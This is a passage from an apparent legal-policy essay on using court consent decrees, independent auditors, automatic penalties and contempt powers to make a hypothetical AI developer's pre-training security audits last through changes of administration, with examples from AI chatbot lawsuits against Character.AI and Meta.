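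In *Cascade Natural Gas v. El Paso* (1967), the government had won an order forcing El Paso to give up a pipeline company, then agreed to terms that the Supreme Court thought would not restore competition. The Court complained that the government had "knuckled under" and let California and two companies join the case. Lower courts have mostly treated the decision as an exception, because the settlement fell short of what the Court itself had ordered.

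Since 2017, an outsider who joins a case as of right and seeks something that no existing party wants must also show an injury of its own. That is the position of a group trying to enforce audits that neither Larkspur nor the government still wants. Such a group should try to join while the original case is still open, as six health groups did in the tobacco case. If it is a party when the judge enters the decree, it avoids the *Blue Chip* problem.

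### What a judge can do on her own

A judge who depends on the parties for information might never learn that Larkspur had skipped an audit. A monitor who reported directly to her would tell her, and would keep working even if prosecutors changed their minds, unlike the monitor they once planned for Boeing.

Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 court orders and settlements from several industries. They recommend giving a monitor power to inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits on a schedule that follows product development. Auditors should have no financial reason to certify compliance. One of the organizations behind the review represents people suing chatbot companies, so it has an interest in strong remedies, but Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has had uneven results in police cases. The weak FTC assessments of Facebook also show that outside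 assessors achieve little if they rely on what managers say.

A monitor can report a breach but cannot punish it. If no plaintiff acts, the judge can order Larkspur to explain why she should not hold it in contempt. Civil contempt pressures a company to obey, usually through fines that grow until it does. Criminal contempt punishes the company for having disobeyed, so it requires a prosecutor.

The Supreme Court considered who can prosecute contempt of a court order in *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton et Fils* (1987). A judge had ordered several people to stop making counterfeit Vuitton bags. When they apparently continued, he appointed Vuitton's lawyers to prosecute them. The Court threw out the convictions because the lawyers' client had an interest in the result. But it confirmed that judges can start contempt proceedings and appoint a private lawyer to prosecute, since courts would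 otherwise depend on the other branches to defend their authority. Under the current rules, a judge must normally ask government prosecutors first and appoint someone else if they refuse.

A president can end a federal criminal contempt case with a pardon. President Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff, in 2017 after a judge convicted him of disobeying a court order about traffic stops. In 2025 he pardoned the company behind BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, so a corporation can apparently receive a pardon too. The Supreme Court has suggested that pardons do not cover civil contempt, and a president cannot pardon contempt of a state court.

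Prosecutors appointed by judges may also face a constitutional challenge. Two justices wanted to hear one in 2023, arguing that only the executive branch may prosecute. The broad view of the president's executive power in *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthens that argument. Civil contempt would be a legally safer option for Larkspur's judge.

### Making a breach costly without a lawsuit

Public compliance reports let journalists, customers and rival officials notice a breach that the government ignores. Chapman and colleagues warn that these reports often become formulaic and hard to understand, and suggest that companies also publish a few measurements of the harm at issue. Larkspur could publish the date of each audit, the number of serious weaknesses found and how long they took to fix. If a report were false, a state that was not part of the original case could have a new deception claim.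 But full security reports would help thieves, so some findings have to stay secret.

Stipulated penalties are amounts that a company agrees in advance to pay for particular breaches. The plaintiff can collect them without proving how much harm a breach caused. But the federal government's usual wording in pollution decrees lets it waive them in the "unreviewable exercise of its discretion", so officials friendly to the company can choose not to collect.

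The less likely a penalty is to be collected, the larger it has to be to deter a company. Suppose Larkspur would gain $20 million by starting a training run without waiting for the auditors. If it thinks the chance that anyone will collect the penalty is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter it. If the court automatically takes the money from a deposit, any penalty above $20 million is enough.

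A decree can also make a company write a duty into its corporate charter, so that directors who ignore it break their own company's rules. This works without government enforcement, but the people in control can usually amend the charter, as OpenAI's case shows. The duty would be harder to remove if an independent charity held a special share and had to approve any amendment. Even then, the charity's trustees would have to be willing to sue to enforce the duty.

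### Do settlements with AI companies contain safety terms?

Private lawsuits don't depend on who is in government. The best-known one against an AI company began after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and other personalities, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots. A federal judge let her case proceed in May 2025.

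In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement covered Garcia's case and four others, according to ABC17 News, but Dawn reported that the parties did not disclose its terms. Character.AI and the families' lawyers later said they would keep working together on young people's safety. If the settlements contain specific safety duties, the public does not know what they are and could not recognize a breach. Normally, only the families and the companies could enforce them.

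Class actions are more open, because a judge has to approve any settlement. In 2021 the video-calling company Zoom settled one by agreeing to give users more control over security and to create a system for reporting disrupted meetings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five new private complaints against OpenAI, including a proposed class action, so similar terms could follow in AI. But private lawyers often have little reason to stay involved once they are paid. Chapman and colleagues think duties to measure harm over many years suit attorneys general and regulators better, since someone has to keep checking.

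Character.AI publicly adopted some restrictions, such as ending open-ended chats for users under 18. In October 2026 the states complained that this restriction was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states had been negotiating safety terms with the company, but it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October before they reached an agreement. Two days later, 40 attorneys general set out conditions for any sale, including better age checks and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) stressed that a future owner could reverse the company's restrictions.

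In November, 42 attorneys general opposed a sale of Character.AI's assets without safeguards for the chats of more than 21 million US accounts (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Oregon obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' conversations (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). The company's standard sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions on user data (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

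In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the chatbot business and said the new owner was committed to its safety standards. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, and the sale still faced a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The states may yet win conditions at that hearing, but they would have been in a much better position with a decree that already bound any buyer.

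The clearest public duties concerning AI chatbots come from a trial. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico ordered Meta to restrict its AI chatbots as part of a ruling on harm to children, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The court will supervise the changes, and the state can ask it to enforce them. *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the changes last five years. But they protect only children in New Mexico, and Meta had no deadline for introducing them and said it would appeal.

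Meta's larger settlement, reached with 51 attorneys general later that month, does not cover AI chatbots. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) said that a court still had to enter it as a consent judgment. An independent auditor would check compliance, but the public would see only summaries that omit confidential material, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*. Because so many attorneys general are involved, they are unlikely to all be friendly to Meta at the same time.

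### When a lasting term becomes a bad one

An order that is hard to end may keep a mistake in force for years. Suppose Larkspur's decree covers training runs above 10^26 operations, and the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, Larkspur could use about 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one that used to need 10^26, and it could do so without an audit. It might also keep its runs just under the threshold, even if that meant splitting work in ways that made its systems harder to secure.

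A fixed rule can also require an outdated precaution. The FTC's 2022 order made Twitter offer particular forms of multi-factor authentication, in which users prove their identity in more than one way. If the agency had named a method in its 2011 order, it might well have chosen codes sent by text message, which security experts now consider one of the weaker methods. Fixed rules are still the easiest to enforce, because a judge can tell whether a company broke one. They suit duties that are unlikely to go out of date, such as letting an outsider test security before a training run.

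The decree could instead require Larkspur to follow an outside standard as experts update it. This keeps the technical details current without a new court dispute each time, but it lets whoever writes the standard change what the decree requires. If a federal agency writes it, the next administration can weaken the audits by revising the standard, without mentioning Larkspur. An industry committee may include Larkspur's own employees.

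A promise to follow whatever a standards body publishes in 2030 might also be too vague for a judge to punish a breach, because under Federal Rule 65(d) an injunction must describe what it requires in reasonable detail and "not by referring to the complaint or other document". The auditor could avoid this problem by sending each update to the judge, who would add the text to the decree if she approved it.

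Short terms with renewal limit the damage from a badly written decree, but they can leave the renewal decision to a different government. If a three-year decree began in 2027, the winner of the 2028 election would decide whether to ask for more time. Automatic renewal would prevent this, because the decree would continue unless Larkspur showed that the audits were no longer useful. In Meta's settlement, the limits on young people's use last five years but can continue for up to ten if Snap, TikTok and Google accept stricter ones. This condition addresses Meta's complaint about competitors, but it also lets those competitors decide how long the limits last.

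### Larkspur's decree in plain words

Suppose the federal government and two states sue Larkspur in federal court for lying to customers about its security. One state has a Democratic attorney general and the other a Republican. They have good evidence, so the company settles, and in 2027 a judge enters a decree with these main clauses:

1. This decree exists to prevent the theft of Larkspur's model weights. Larkspur accepts that its competitors may never face audits, that training methods will change, and that future governments may oppose this decree.
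2. Larkspur may not start a covered training run until an independent auditor has tried to break into its systems and confirmed in writing that Larkspur has fixed every serious weakness.
3. This decree covers any run that uses more than 10^26 operations. It also covers any run that Larkspur or the auditor expects to produce a model at least as capable as Larkspur's best model in 2027.
4. The judge appoints the auditor. Larkspur pays for the audits in advance, into an account that the court controls. The auditor may demand information only about security and planned training runs.
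5. The auditor sends every report to the judge and all three plaintiffs at the same time, and publishes a summary that would not help a thief.
6. Each year the auditor proposes better ways to test security. A change takes effect when the judge adds it to this decree, and no change may make theft more likely.
7. If Larkspur starts a covered run without the auditor's confirmation, the court takes $50 million from a deposit that Larkspur has made, and Larkspur must refill it. No plaintiff has to ask for this money, and no plaintiff can waive it.
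8. Either state may enforce this decree alone. So may any customer that stores confidential data with Larkspur. If nobody acts within 60 days after the auditor reports a breach, Larkspur must explain to the judge why she should not hold it in contempt.
9. Anyone who wants to weaken or end this decree must show that the change would not make theft more likely, even if every party agrees to it. The public has 60 days to comment, and the judge may appoint a lawyer to argue against the change.
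10. If a new law forbids the audits, they stop only for as long as that law applies. This decree then lasts that much longer, and the plaintiffs may revive the claims they gave up.
11. This decree lasts six years and continues for another three unless Larkspur shows that its weights no longer need this protection. The plaintiffs may pursue old breaches for four years after it ends. It binds anyone who buys Larkspur's models or business.

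Larkspur might gain $20 million by skipping an audit, so the $50 million payment would deter it as long as it thought the chance of paying was above 40%. Clause 4 limits what the auditor can demand, which protects Larkspur from officials who might use the decree to punish it for its politics.

### Testing the clauses

Now suppose an administration that opposes the audits takes office in January 2029.

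| How the audits could end | What the decree does about it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A judge sets the decree aside | Either state can object, and clause 9 requires evidence about theft | Both states could change their minds too |
| A judge modifies it | Clauses 6 and 9 rule out changes that make theft more likely | Experts may disagree about what makes theft more likely |
| Officials stop enforcing it | The auditor tells the judge, the court takes the payment, and others can enforce the decree | Larkspur could hide a run from the auditor |
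| Newer law overrides it | Clause 10 pauses the audits and revives the old claims | Congress could cancel this decree and the claims by name |
| It expires, or stops covering new models | Clause 3 also considers ability, and clause 11 renews the decree | It still ends in 2036, unless a pause extends it |

The decree holds up best against non-enforcement, because a penalty is now possible even if the new administration does nothing. It is most vulnerable if both states and the new administration agree with Larkspur, since they could then jointly ask the judge to remove clause 9 and then end the decree under the more permissive test for unopposed changes. She might well agree, because the antitrust cases offer little support for refusing.

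Larkspur's judge could at least hear the opposing argument before ruling. In 2025 the Justice Department asked Judge Dale Ho to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Because neither side would argue against the request, Ho appointed Paul Clement, a former solicitor general, to advise him. Ho then dismissed the charges permanently, although the government had wanted to be able to bring them again. He could not force prosecutors to continue, but Larkspur's judge would have more control because the decree is already her court's order.

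Clause 3 also has a drawback. Capable models may become cheap and common, and by 2033 Larkspur might have to wait weeks for an audit before training a model when anyone could download a comparable one for free. Larkspur could seek relief under Clause 9, since nobody needs to steal something that is already public. A fixed list of covered models would have been clearer, but it would not have covered new models.

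Larkspur would probably resist clauses 7, 8 and 9, so the plaintiffs might have to make concessions. They could first drop the customers' right to enforce the decree, because customers rarely know enough about a developer's security to use it. They could also reasonably accept a shorter term. They should hold out for the two states' power to act alone and for the automatic payment, even if that means fewer years of audits.
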